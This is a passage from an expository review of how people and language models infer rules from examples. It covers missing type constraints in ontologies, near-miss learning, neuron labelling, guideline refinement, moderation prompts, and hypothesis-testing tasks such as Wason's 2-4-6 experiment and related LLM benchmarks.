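Three of the four causes cannot explain these omissions. The examples included cases that broke the missing condition, some of those cases differed from positive ones in no other way, and the letters have no everyday meaning that might imply the condition. The remaining explanations are that the models prefer short rules or have difficulty keeping track of long conditions.

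The error counts are weaker evidence of a preference for short conditions than they appear. The instruction to give the smallest set of rules may have encouraged short conditions. Every task also had at least one rule whose condition was as long as the prompt allowed. A model that respected the limit could shorten that condition but not lengthen it, so some of the imbalance between the two kinds of error comes from the design of the tasks.

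The models also did not prefer short answers overall. In the four-letter tasks where GPT-4o found a correct rule, it wrote about eleven rules, judging by its scores, when three would have been enough. Sun and Saparov likewise found that models often give longer explanations than necessary. A model can evidently leave out part of a condition and still write an answer that is too long.

### Conditions that the wording seems to supply

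When a model leaves out a type because a word already suggests it, the omission does little harm if the word suggests the right type to everyone who uses the rule. But a word can suggest the wrong type. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) describes an insurance database in which a relation called "against" links a claim to a particular item of coverage within a policy. A language model writing queries for the database typically treated the relation as linking a claim to the policy itself. The database's definitions gave the correct type, but the model relied on its general knowledge of insurance.

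*LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) found a related problem when a model proposed links between scientific concepts. The main fault among 85 invalid links was joining similar-sounding terms for incompatible things. The model often linked machine-learning concepts such as "Training" and "Optimization" to microscopy procedures whose names contained similar words.

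In both cases, the model inferred types from words when it should have used definitions. A model could therefore plausibly treat "founded by" as implying its types, but neither study tests whether models leave conditions out for that reason. Comparing a model's own labels with a literal reading of its written rule, as described at the end of the previous section, could help test this.

### Type constraints in definitions written by models

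Database designers record type constraints in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a database and the relations between them. A relation's domain is the type required of x ("organisation" in the founder rule), and its range is the type required of y ("person"). Counting the domains and ranges missing from definitions that models infer from labelled examples would measure these omissions directly. No one appears to have published such a count, although several studies have measured something close to it.

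*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that creates an ontology from ordinary text. A language model extracts facts and gives each entity a type, and the system arranges the types in a hierarchy. For each relation, the system takes the narrowest type that covers all the types observed on each side. If the founded things are companies, universities and charities, for example, the domain might be "organisation". GPT-5.1 compared the results with ontologies that people had written. The table gives the spread of results across two models, two datasets, and both domains and ranges, with no starting ontology and no added limit on the hierarchy.

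| What GPT-5.1 compared | Same as the reference | Broader | Narrower | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types given to single entities | 27–59% | 11–37% | 15–29% | 6–12% |
| Domains and ranges of relations | 9–36% | 31–60% | 1–14% | 13–54% |

The types assigned to single entities were sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow, but the domains and ranges were much more often too broad than too narrow. This is because a fixed procedure, not the model, combines the types into domains and ranges. The constraint has to cover every type observed, so one entity with an overly broad type can widen it for the whole relation. If the model labels one charity as "thing", the domain becomes "thing" and excludes nothing. Even a learner that always chooses the narrowest type covering its examples will lose a type constraint if one example is wrong.

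In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote ontologies for UniProt, a protein database, from a summary of its contents. In one version, they replaced the names with meaningless codes to make it harder for the model to rely on what it already knew about UniProt. The domains and ranges it wrote were a subset of those that a program had derived from the same data. However, the summary already listed the types found on each side of every relation, so the model only had to select type constraints from it. That is much easier than inferring from a few labelled cases that type constraints are needed.

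Claude also added statements that certain types have no members in common, which can determine whether a type constraint excludes anything. In the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for ontologies, a domain is used to infer types. If the domain of "founded by" is "organisation" and someone enters (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great), an OWL reasoner infers that Saint Petersburg is an organisation. A contradiction arises only if the ontology also declares that no city is an organisation. Orzechowski and colleagues instead use the domain to check the data, so the same entry would fail. Even when a model's definition includes the right types, its users therefore have to know whether the domain is meant for inferring types or checking data.

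Models can also make type constraints too narrow by misusing OWL. Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, asked three models to write ontologies from lists of questions that a database should be able to answer. They then scanned the results with OOPS!, a program that detects common mistakes. The most common critical mistake was giving a relation more than one domain or range. For example, a model might list "company" and "charity" as two domains of "founded by" to allow either, but OWL then requires anything that has a founder to be both. With one way of prompting, the scan found 23 such mistakes for GPT-4, 32 for Llama-3.1-405B and 1 for o1-preview; with another, it found 4, 15 and 0.

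Lippolis and colleagues reported only critical mistakes, which don't include missing domains and ranges. The OOPS! scanner does warn about these, as the designers of the *Procedural Knowledge Ontology (PKO)* (2025) found when they scanned their own work. Researchers could therefore use it to count them in ontologies written by models. *OntoExtend* (2026) applied the scanner to additions that models had made to existing ontologies and found no systematic new defects. The scanner reported missing annotations in one of those ontologies, probably because the original had none and the model was told to follow the original's style. A model might leave out type constraints for the same reason. *OntoURL* (2025) found that models often failed to write valid constraints at all, and that adding two or four examples to the prompt helped only modestly.

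A count would also have to separate mistakes from deliberate choices. For example, the PKO designers gave no formal domain or range to some relations borrowed from other ontologies, and recorded the types they used in a looser annotation instead.

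## What negative examples and written conditions add

A user who wants the founder rule to require x to be an organisation can give a negative example in which x is not one, or state the condition in words. Both methods require the user to have already thought of the condition, and several research groups have looked for methods that avoid this requirement.

### The arch program

Patrick Winston introduced the near miss in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which describes a program that learned what an arch is from a few arrangements of toy blocks. He goes through the program's steps in *Lecture 15* of a later MIT course.

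The program works with descriptions that list the blocks and the relations between them. The first example is an arch with two upright blocks and a white block across the top. Its description includes a "supports" relation between each upright and the top block. The teacher then shows the same three blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and says that this is not an arch. When the program compares the two descriptions, only the "supports" relations differ, so it changes "supports" to "must support". The table shows this step and the next four.

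| Case shown | Label | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Top block no longer rests on the uprights | not an arch | uprights must support the top |
| Uprights pushed together | not an arch | uprights must not touch |
| Top block painted red | arch | top may be white or red |
| Top block painted blue | arch | top may be any colour (if there are only three) |
| Wedge on top instead of a brick | arch | top may be a brick or a wedge |

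The near misses narrow the rule by adding conditions, and the positive examples widen it by loosening them. The teacher changes one feature at every step, so the label shows whether that feature matters. Someone who suspects a condition can therefore test a case that breaks it and learn from either label.

Even this example involves an assumption. The first near miss removes both "supports" relations together, so the label proves only that an arch needs at least one of them. The program assumes that an arch needs both because it treats the two missing relations as a single difference.

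Most negative examples differ from the positive ones in so many ways that a learner can infer almost nothing from them. Suppose there are 1,000 founded things and 1,000 founders, each thing has one founder, and 600 of the 1,000 founding pairs meet both type constraints. Of the million possible pairs, 999,400 are negative, but only the 400 founding pairs that fail a type constraint can show that the constraint matters. A random negative example has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being one of these, so a learner would need about 1,730 random negative examples for an even chance of seeing at least one.

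A teacher can choose a useful case directly only if they know or suspect which condition is missing. A user has little reason to think of (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) unless they already wonder whether cities count. The learner's descriptions must also include the relevant feature. Winston's descriptions left out the heights of the blocks, so his program could not have learned a condition about height.

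Outside a world of toy blocks, a near miss usually differs from the positive examples in several ways. Saint Petersburg, unlike Microsoft and Ford, is not an organisation, but it is also Russian and more than 300 years old. A learner could explain its negative label by adding "x is American" or "x dates from after 1800" to the rule, because both conditions fit Microsoft and Ford and exclude Saint Petersburg.

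*Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* presents a program called ALIGN that finds near misses without a teacher's help. It searches a store of labelled examples for a negative one that closely resembles a positive one. On hand-drawn sketches and concepts from strategy-game maps, ALIGN did better than generalising by analogy alone. It can reveal a missing condition that nobody suspected, but only if the store contains an example that violates it.

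### Finding near misses for neurons

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to say what a neuron in a neural network responds to. They usually collect the images that produce the neuron's highest activations (the numbers it outputs for each input) and have a model name what those images share. The images are all positive examples and cover only part of what the neuron does. If the images of cartons often include cats, a neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat".

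*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) added near misses that a program can find automatically. For each top image, the program looks for the most similar image among those that excite the neuron less than average. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then receives nine top images and nine of these counterparts, and has to name what is present in the first set and absent from the second.

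They tested this on 200 neurons of a sparse autoencoder, an added network that splits a model's activity into separate features. Each vision-language model wrote three labels per neuron. When the models were given the counterparts, the average number of different labels among each model's 600 labels rose from 390 to 529. The labels also matched the neurons' activations better for all but one model, with the largest gain, over 18%, for InternVL3-38B.

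The researchers also used the counterparts to choose a label from a fixed list. An existing method, SemanticLens, represents images and labels as vectors and picks the label closest to the average of the top images. The new method first removes from each top image what it shares with its counterpart:

adjusted vector = p − γ(p·n)n

Here p is the vector of the top image and n is the vector of its counterpart, both of length 1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared part to remove. To test a label, the researchers generated images from it and measured how strongly the images excited the neuron, as a share of its highest activation.

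| Network | SemanticLens | New method, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 34% |
| Sparse autoencoder, "top-k" type | 50% | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard type | 29% | 35% |

SemanticLens gave one neuron a label for spiders, which appeared in almost all the top images. The new method's label was "spider web", which activated the neuron far more strongly. The counterparts showed spiders and insects without webs. The new method also gives more weight to images with higher activations, so the subtraction may not account for the whole gain.

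Adding labels written by a vision-language model to the fixed list also raised the scores. The average increase across methods was 8.0% when the labels were based on top images alone and 10.3% when they were based on both top images and near misses. Most of the benefit therefore came from having more descriptive labels to choose from, and the near misses added a smaller amount.

Subtraction can also remove a condition that the label needs. One neuron responded to elephants, and its counterparts showed other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting what the two sets shared removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". Full subtraction would be just as harmful in the founder example, because (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) shares with every positive example the founding relation,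 which the rule requires. Winston's program avoids this mistake because it adds a condition for the difference and keeps the shared relations.

The same weakness appeared with photographs of skin lesions, where the top images and their counterparts were almost identical (an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1). Full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens when both chose from the original list of diagnoses. The new method had the best score of all when it used γ = 0.5 and labels based on both sets of images.

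A label that describes every top image may still be too broad. "Animal" describes all the top images of a neuron that responds to cats, but most animals do not excite it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies with human raters checked labels only against the top images, which measures recall but ignores other images that the label wrongly covers.

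They instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled thing across a whole dataset. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. A small random sample would cost less but might contain no images of a rare thing. They mostly sampled images on which the neuron's activation and an inexpensive model's guess about the label were informative, then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for similar accuracy.

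Raters also make mistakes. In a trial, they were wrong about 13% of the time. If a feature appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate will report it in about 9 of those 10, but also in about 129 images that don't contain it. Using Bayes's rule to combine several ratings cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two changes reduced the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

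The best method in that study was Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron with a weighted list such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Linear Explanations also had the highest correlation when Bouanani and colleagues used a model in place of human raters to compare it with their own method. Their near misses helped more with finding labels that excite a neuron strongly than with describing its responses across all images.

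### Turning mistakes into written conditions

A researcher can also find a missing condition by applying the current rule and studying its mistakes. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, automated this for annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell people what to mark in a text. The task was named entity recognition, which here meant marking the names of things such as diseases and chemicals in biomedical abstracts. Their procedure is a loop:

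1. A language model marks ten abstracts according to the current guidelines.
2. A program compares the result with experts' markings, groups the disagreements by type and selects the largest group.
3. The model compares those mistakes with cases it got right and describes the pattern that separates them.
4. The model turns the pattern into one principle that states when to apply it (IF), what to do (THEN) and when it does not apply (EXCEPT).
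5. The model adds the principle to the guidelines and marks the abstracts again.

The loop ends when the markings are accurate enough or a revision brings no improvement. In the second case, the program discards that revision.

In one run, the model missed seven mentions of general types of disease. Many were in lists of a patient's features, as in a sentence about a family with microcephaly and short stature. In simplified form, the resulting principle was: IF a medical condition appears in a list of features, THEN mark it as a type of disease, EXCEPT when it only modifies another noun, such as "gene", or is a general term for a process. After this revision, the model missed only one such mention, but it made a new mistake in a sentence about a disorder that causes copper to build up in the body.

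The THEN part makes the guidelines accept more cases, and the EXCEPT part keeps them from becoming too broad. The seven mistakes alone could not have supplied the exception, because the model should have accepted all seven cases. The prompt required the model to state an exception and gave it the existing guidelines and some correct markings to check against.

The researchers then tested the guidelines on 100 other abstracts from each collection. The table gives F1 scores for two of the three collections.

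| Collection and model | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease, GPT-5 | 46% | 73% | 76% |
| NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 63% | 66% |
| NCBI Disease, DeepSeek | 31% | 55% | 56% |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 76% | 77% |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 58% | 64% | 65% |

Refinement added 1 to 3 percentage points, while supplying the original guidelines had added 5 to 27. The gains from refinement were statistically significant on all three collections for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues suggest that ten abstracts may be too few, since many kinds of disagreement may never appear in them.

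*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that used GPT-4o and five abstracts at a time. F1 was 36% without guidelines, 46% with them and 50% after automatic revision. It reached 58% when a human expert revised the guidelines using the model's report on its errors. The expert's version was much better for disease names that modify another noun, but worse than the automatic one for phrases that name several diseases at once.

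Some of GPT-4o's mistakes involved conventions that can't be inferred from the ordinary meanings of words. For example, the experts marked "tumor" as a disease because the medical vocabulary they followed lists it with cancer, but GPT-4o often didn't mark it.

Refining guidelines from mistakes can uncover a condition that nobody suspected beforehand, but only if some cases where the condition matters are correctly labelled. If the ten abstracts contain no such case, leaving out the condition produces no mistakes to correct.

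### Showing cases or stating conditions

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares written conditions with labelled examples, using posts from the social network Bluesky. Models had to decide whether a post needed a moderation label, such as "rude", "threat" or "graphic media". One prompt contained a short description of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules with exceptions. The other kept the short descriptions but replaced the guidelines and rules with ten posts that Bluesky had given each label and ten safe posts.

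The researchers labelled 4,000 posts themselves as a reference. The table gives results for 1,000 posts picked at random. These results were obtained with the examples most typical of each label, which worked better than randomly chosen examples.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written policy | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 53% | 67% | 59% |
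| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written policy | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 27% | 88% | 42% |

The F1 scores are similar, but with examples, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra found more of the harmful posts and also flagged more safe ones. Only about 25 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so missing or finding one changes recall by about four percentage points, and differences of one or two points in F1 mean little.

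The missing conditions seem to have been mostly exceptions. The written policy allows crude language that expresses exasperation or exaggeration without attacking anyone. It also allows harsh criticism of ideas, as long as it does not attack people for their religion, race or another protected characteristic. Majumdar and colleagues looked at 27 posts that Gemma 4 had judged safe under the written policy but harmful after seeing examples. Their own labels agreed with the judgement under the written policy for 22 of them. Many of those 22 posts contained mild profanity or political argument, and Gemma 4 most often called them rude.

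This may have more to do with which examples were chosen than with a general weakness of examples. The safe posts in the prompt came from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies. A government announcement differs from a rude post in almost every way, so a model cannot learn from it that swearing at a situation is allowed. A safe post containing a swear word would have been a near miss, but the prompts probably contained few or none.

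The comparison also favoured the written policy in another way. The researchers' criteria counted strong language aimed at nobody as safe, much as the written exceptions did, but the labels on the harmful examples came from Bluesky, whose moderation was sometimes stricter. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers judged 16% to be safe. Some of the examples may therefore have taught a stricter rule than the one used for scoring.

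Choosing examples that resembled the post under review made over-flagging worse. On average, the ten models flagged 14% of safe random posts when given typical examples and 29% when given similar ones. A harmless post with a swear word would be matched with harmful posts that used similar words, while the safe examples still came from organisations. Similar examples help a model find the boundary of a rule only if they include cases from both sides of it.

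Models and people can also disagree about how to apply written conditions. Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen3.5, received the same full policy but sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. When asked for the relevant wording, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of "rude", and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. The two researchers who reviewed these disputes agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. The experiments with GPT-3 also showed that an instruction does not always overcome a model's preference for a different rule.

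When stating the conditions works as well as giving examples, stating them saves time or money. The examples, which often included images, made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the cost of using Gemini by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra by 32.

### Learning without labelled negatives

In some tasks, a program can create and label its own negative examples. *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (Patsantzis, 2026) describes Poker, a program that does this for inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules written as logical statements. Poker starts with positive examples and a general set of building blocks for rules.

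Suppose the target rule is "some 1s followed by the same number of 0s", and the positive examples are 10, 1100 and 111000. Three candidate rules fit:

- equal numbers: some 1s followed by the same number of 0s
- no more 0s: some 1s followed by no more 0s than 1s
- anything: any string of 1s and 0s

Poker uses the candidates to generate new strings and provisionally treats each one as negative. If it generates 110, it removes the second and third candidates, which accept that string. The "equal numbers" rule still accepts all the positive examples, so Poker keeps the negative label. If it then generates 11110000, treating that string as negative removes the last candidate and leaves no rule that accepts the positive examples, so Poker restores the "equal numbers" rule and labels the string positive.

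Patsantzis tested Poker on six kinds of binary string, including palindromes and balanced brackets written as 1s and 0s. Without generated examples, it accepted far too many strings. With more generated examples, it got better at both accepting correct strings and rejecting incorrect ones. A comparable program that could not generate negative examples accepted too many strings throughout.

Poker replaces labelled negatives with a restricted set of candidate rules and an assumption about new cases. It limits the number of statements in a rule, which keeps the set of candidates finite, so the endless chain of ever larger sets in Gold's theorem cannot arise. It also assumes that a new case is negative unless that would contradict the positive examples, which favours narrow rules. If the candidates included a rule that listed only the three strings shown, Poker could keep that rule and wrongly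 label 11110000 as negative. Its success therefore depends on which candidates the restrictions allow.

Suppose a learner used the same procedure on the 18 founder rules, with only the Gates and Ford pairs as labelled examples. If it generated (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great), it would correctly label the pair as negative, because rules that require x to be an organisation still fit both labelled examples. But it would also label (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) as negative, because "company founded by a person" fits both examples too. The learner would add the missing type constraints, but the constraint on x would be too strict.

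## Rules that are too narrow, and how models test them

A learner that answers "company founded by a person" in the founder example has mistaken a coincidence in the examples for part of the rule. Most of the learners described so far could use only the cases they were given. A learner that can ask about new cases can discover this kind of error, but only if it asks about the right ones.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

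In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

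Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models on a similar task, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule.

The most common wrong first answer was "numbers increasing by 2". A student with this rule in mind might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told both times that the numbers fitted, because every such set is also in increasing order. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before answering, an average of eight compared with fewer than four.

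Students did not always abandon a rule after learning that it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Wason points out that only a set that breaks the student's rule and fits the correct one can eliminate the student's rule. If the student's rule is that the numbers increase by 2, the set 1, 2, 3 can do this. The set 6, 4, 2 also breaks the student's rule, but it breaks the correct rule too, so the answer is "no" under both.

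The starting example made the mistake likely. By the size principle, a learner who assumes that 2, 4, 6 was drawn at random from the sets that fit the rule has good reason to favour a narrow rule. But Wason had picked the example because it also fitted many rules narrower than his own. Because the task used numbers, students could also never run out of sets that fitted their own rule. In an earlier experiment by other psychologists, people chose from 81 cards showing coloured shapes, so someone who guessed "red circles" when the rule was "red figures" could try only nine red circles before having to try something else.

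### Which test can refute which rule

Psychologists often cite this experiment as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Klayman and Ha argue that much of what is called confirmation bias is a habit of using positive tests. In a positive test, the learner checks a case that fits their current rule, and in a negative test, one that doesn't. Whether the habit does harm depends on how the current rule relates to the correct one.

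A positive test refutes the current rule if the case turns out not to fit, and a negative test refutes it if the case does fit. The table gives an example of each for several wrong answers to the founder problem.

| Current rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: "company founded by a person" | none exists | (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) |
| Too broad: "x was founded by y" | (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) | none exists |
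| Partly overlapping: "x is a company that y founded" | (Visa, Bank of America) | (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) |
| Disjoint: "y has run x but did not found it" | (Microsoft, Satya Nadella) | (Microsoft, Bill Gates) |

A rule that is too narrow accepts only cases that the target rule also accepts, so positive tests, which try cases the rule accepts, always confirm it. Negative tests, which try cases the rule rejects, likewise can't expose a rule that is too broad, because the target rule rejects those cases too.

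A learner that tests only examples its rule rejects will therefore never discover a condition it has left out. A model that has written "x was founded by y" could ask about (Apple, Tim Cook) and many other pairs in which y did not found x, and each answer would agree with its rule. To find the missing type constraints, it has to ask about unusual pairs that its rule accepts, such as a city and its founder. (Apple, Steve Jobs) is also a positive test, but it is too similar to the original examples to reveal the missing constraints.

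Klayman and Ha regard positive testing as a good general strategy under common conditions, and the founder example shows one reason. As before, 1,000 of a million possible pairs link a thing to its founder, 600 of these fit the target rule, and 400 of the 600 involve companies. A random positive test of "x was founded by y" has a 40% chance of refuting it. A random negative test of "company founded by a person" has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance, because 200 of the 999,600 pairs that rule rejects fit the target rule. A learner therefore has to choose its negative tests carefully, for example by asking about a charity and its founder.

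Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the 2-4-6 task that people found much easier. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept the rule but called each set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated the two words as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. Looking for examples of MED led them to sets they would otherwise have had little reason to try.

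### Accidental conditions in models' rules

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted Wason's task for language models. It used 50 hidden rules, each applying to a set of three numbers. For each rule, the model started with no example, could test up to 30 sets, and then had one guess, which had to match the rule exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, guessing 14 rules correctly (28%). These models are now two years old, but records of their games show how accidental conditions get into a rule.

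In one game, the rule was that no number could be larger than the one before it. OpenAI's o1-preview found that 1, 1, 1 fitted, tried four more sets of equal numbers, and guessed "all three are equal" after using only nine of its 30 tests. The other four tests were sets of unequal numbers, such as 1, 2, 3. None of them fitted, which seemed to support the guess, but all four ended higher than they began. A decreasing set such as 3, 2, 1 would have fitted the rule and refuted the guess.

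In another game, the numbers had to be whole and no two could share a factor greater than 1. OpenAI's o1-mini found this rule but added that every number must lie between −3 and 3. All 12 of its tests that fitted the rule used numbers in this range. It also tried three sets of whole numbers that went outside the range, including 4, 5, 6, but each set also had two numbers that shared a factor. Because each set broke both conditions, o1-mini could not tell which one mattered. The set 3, 4, 5 would have shown that larger numbers were allowed.

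Banatt and colleagues also gave models the results of tests that another model had chosen, to separate the ability to infer rules from the ability to choose tests. With tests chosen by a GPT-4o model, o1-mini identified 19 of the 50 rules, compared with 13 when it chose its own. This suggests that o1-mini was better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at collecting it.

In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) found similar errors in newer models playing Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule about which cards they may play. An updated version from Hugging Face, the AI company where Louapre works, covers 15 models and 26 rules. A model holds 12 cards, plays one per turn for up to 30 turns, and sees whether the rule allows that card. Each turn, it must also state its best guess at the rule and how confident it is.

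In one round, ranks had to come in pairs. The accepted cards were the six of spades, six of diamonds, nine of spades, nine of diamonds, seven of spades, seven of diamonds and nine of spades. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly proposed this rule, but added that spades and diamonds must alternate and that each rank could appear only twice. The suits had alternated by coincidence. The limit of two per rank was already wrong, because the accepted cards included three nines. Playing the nine of hearts, if the model had one, would have refuted both extra conditions.

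To measure how common this was, Louapre translated rules into code and compared the complexity of each proposed rule with that of the real one. The median ratio was 1.32 for GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and close to 1 for most of the others, although it varied widely from round to round. So these models did not generally add conditions, but they were far too confident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

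The best models usually found the rule eventually. GPT 5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns before announcing a rule it already had right. Waiting a turn loses one point and a wrong guess loses two, so a player should guess when the probability of being right is above two-thirds. Louapre did not analyse whether models chose cards that could refute their rules, and had no human players for comparison.

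### Starting from too narrow a category

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, designed a game in which the first guess will usually be too narrow. The player sees three items and has to find the category they share. If the target is "animal", the items might all come from a narrower category such as "vertebrate". The player can then test more items, three at a time. It states its current rule with each test and learns whether all three items belong to the target category. It can also guess the category as often as it likes within a limit of 20 turns.

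The researchers ran 100 games with each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among the models that answer without long reasoning, with 41%. Reasoning did not help the smallest models, since GPT-5-Nano succeeded in only 12% of games and Qwen3.5-9B in 21%.

In one of GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games, the target was "body part". The starting items were thermoreceptor, lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and third eye, which all came from the subcategory "sense organ".

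| Turn | Items tested, or guess | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | fits |
| 2 | retina, cochlea, neuron | does not fit |
| 3 | magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | fits |
| 4 | guess: "sensory organs or sensory receptors" | wrong |
| 5 | retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | fits |
| 6 | heart, kidney, lung | fits |
| 7 | guess: "anatomical body parts" | right |

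On turn 2, the model included a neuron to check whether the rule extended beyond sense organs. The answer seemed to support the model's rule, but the correct rule also excluded the neuron, because a neuron is a cell and did not count as a body part. The heart, kidney and lung were more useful tests because they fitted the correct rule but not the model's.

Models that relied more on positive tests found fewer categories. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without long reasoning. The same pattern appeared within single models. For GPT-5.2-Chat, 20% of tests were positive in games it won and 50% in games it lost.

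The design of the game explains much of this. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare each stated rule with the target, the rule was too narrow in more than half of the tests for almost every model. Only a negative test can refute such a rule. Negative testing would have been a disadvantage if the starting items had suggested a rule that was too broad. A high score in this game is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would notice a missing type constraint.

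In one of GPT-5.2-Chat's failures, for example, the target was "artifact", meaning something made by people, and the starting items were relay, primary coil and solenoid. Negative tests quickly showed that capacitors and gears also fitted. The model then guessed "tangible physical objects", which is too broad. It now needed a positive test, such as a rock. Five turns later it tried rocks, trees and rivers, which did not fit, but by then it was considering "man-made components or parts of engineered systems". It later found that chairs, cars and desks fitted too. Together, these answers were clear evidence that the rule was man-made objects, but the model never guessed it.

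The model tried rules about spelling and sound instead. It once guessed that the items shared the letter "o", although "relay", one of the three starting items, does not contain it. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost, GLM-5 in 98% and GPT-OSS-120B in 84%. All three proposed them significantly less often in games they won. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B showed no significant difference between lost and won games.

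These percentages may exaggerate the link between spelling rules and failure. A lost game lasts 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat won its games in 5.6 turns on average, so it had far more chances to propose a spelling rule in the games it lost. The researchers also identified these rules by searching for words such as "letter" and "syllable". A model may propose spelling rules because it has no better guesses left, which would make them a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

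Another weakness is that each model judged its own games. A separate copy, which was given the target, decided whether the items fitted it and whether a guess was right. A person checked one test and one guess from each game, and most models had judged between 85% and 95% of these correctly. After accounting for the share of positive tests, models were no less likely to succeed in games with a detected judging mistake, so Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that poor judging does not explain the failures.

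This check was too limited to rule out mistakes by the judge. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, ten answers will include at least one mistake in 65% of games, but checking two of them will reveal a mistake in only 19%. The judge also decided whether each test was positive or negative, so differences between models in the share of positive tests may partly reflect how the judge classified them.

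### Two prompts from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether instructions that help people with the 2-4-6 task also help models. They used eight models and ran three of them both with and without a thinking mode (in which the model reasons at length before answering), giving 11 settings. In each of 80 games, a model saw one set of three numbers, then alternated for 45 rounds between stating its current guess at the rule and testing a new set. It succeeded if it ever stated the right rule.

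Each starting set fitted four rules, and each of the four was the target in one game. For instance, the set −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

The first prompt, Think-in-Opposites, has the model pick one feature of the example and test a set with the opposite feature. If the new set still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant. The second, Dual-Goal, is based on the DAX and MED experiment and has the model state a rule for each word. The table averages the success rates that Jhaveri and colleagues report for the individual settings.

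| Settings | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The paper's summary gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%. These figures match the average over the two prompts in the six settings with thinking. Averaged the same way, all eleven settings show a rise from 32% to 39%. In the settings without thinking, Dual-Goal made the models worse on average.

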